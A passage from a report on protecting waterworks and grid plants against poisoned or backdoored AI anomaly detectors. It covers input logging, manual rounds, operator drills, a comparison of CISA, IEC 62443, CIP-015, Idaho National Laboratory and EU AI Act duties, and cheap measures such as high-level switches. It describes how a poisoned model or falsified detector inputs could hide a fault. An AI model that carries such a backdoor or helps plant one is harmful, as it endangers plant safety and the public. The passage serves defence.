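The fifth step works only if the plant records what the detector receives. In the BATADAL attack, the historian could hold the true pump states while the detector receives false ones, so an investigator who checked only the historian would find no trigger. CISA recommends logging the inputs, outputs and times. At 43 eight-byte readings a minute, the inputs take up about 180 megabytes a year, so even a small utility can keep them for decades. Spirito and colleagues suggest that nuclear regulators require plants to keep the outputs of such models for the facility's lifetime.

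Manual readings have to be frequent enough to prevent the damage. If a fault begins just after one round, staff find it on the next and still need time to respond. If a tank overflows an hour after a fault begins and closing the valve takes ten minutes, rounds 45 minutes apart leave a margin of five minutes. Small utilities can't keep up such frequent rounds for weeks, which is another reason to have an automatic high-level switch.

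Staff also need to practice for times when the detector fails. CISA warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually, and recommends teaching them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. A useful drill would begin without an alarm, since drills that always begin with one only prepare staff for a detector that works. The supervisor would give the operator plausible readings and one gauge reading that contradicts them, then measure how long the operator takes to stop the pump.

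### Guidance and law

Current rules deal with training data more often than with backdoors, and most of them are voluntary or not yet in force.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Training data | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's principles | Voluntary | Mention data poisoning | Not mentioned |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | No specific rules | No specific rules |
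| CIP-015 | Mandatory for many North American grid systems, in stages | Not covered | Not covered |
| Idaho National Laboratory's recommendations | Advice for advanced reactors | Protection and validation | Mentioned |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Measures against poisoning | Covered in substance but not by name |

CISA and its partners tell plants to protect training data against deliberate and accidental poisoning and to include poisoning in their threat models. They also advise plants to demand that vendors give details about the AI in their products and allow plants to switch it off. Their principles do not cover how to test a model for hidden behaviour.

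IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It requires plants to be divided into zones with controlled connections between them, and it sets requirements for product development. These measures make it harder to reach the historian or the detector, but the series has no specific tests for a poisoned model. According to CISA's principles, international AI standards mostly address office IT rather than industrial plants.

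The first version of CIP-015, a standard written by NERC, requires monitoring of network traffic inside the protected perimeter for high- and medium-impact grid systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2025). FERC, the US energy regulator, approved it on 26 June 2025 (NERC, *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*). Certain control centres must comply first, and others have another 24 months (Inside Privacy, *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*).

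FERC approved the second version of NERC's standard, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026, as the security vendor Dragos reports in *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026). It extends monitoring to systems that control or record access, including some outside the perimeter. This could reveal an intruder who moves through the network to alter a historian, but probably not a vendor who delivers a backdoored model or an insider who uses a legitimate account to choose bad training data. The standard does not apply to waterworks.

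Idaho National Laboratory's 2022 recommendations are the most specific about backdoors. Spirito and colleagues advise reactor designers to look for altered datasets, replace models regularly with retrained ones and watch for prediction errors that lean in one direction. They also want incident teams to learn how to examine a suspicious model. Regular replacement helps only if the new model does not learn from the same poisoned data.

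The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 will require suitable measures against the manipulation of training data and pretrained components, which covers the main ways to plant a backdoor. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

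Some anomaly detectors may fall outside these duties. The Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore face different duties for the same model, depending on whether it sells the detector to prevent overflows or to detect intruders.

### What a small utility could afford first

A small waterworks should first install a high-level switch that stops the inlet pump without using the PLC, SCADA or the detector. Such switches are usually cheap compared with a detector, and they work even if every computer in the plant is compromised. Staff have to test the switch regularly, because it can be out of action without anyone noticing, as happened at Buncefield.

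Removing the detector's ability to control equipment costs almost nothing and prevents false alarms from operating pumps directly. The utility can then add a few rules to its existing software: a list of permitted pump states, a check that running pumps have flow, and a mass balance for each tank with meters on its inlets and outlets. Where a meter is missing, buying one may improve protection more than buying a better detection model.

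After that, the utility should start saving the detector's inputs, keep an offline copy of each model, and write a one-page procedure that staff practise once a year. Most of the cost is staff time. A data diode or a second commercial detector can wait until these measures work, because neither will stop a tank from overflowing if the first detector raises no alarm and nobody is watching.
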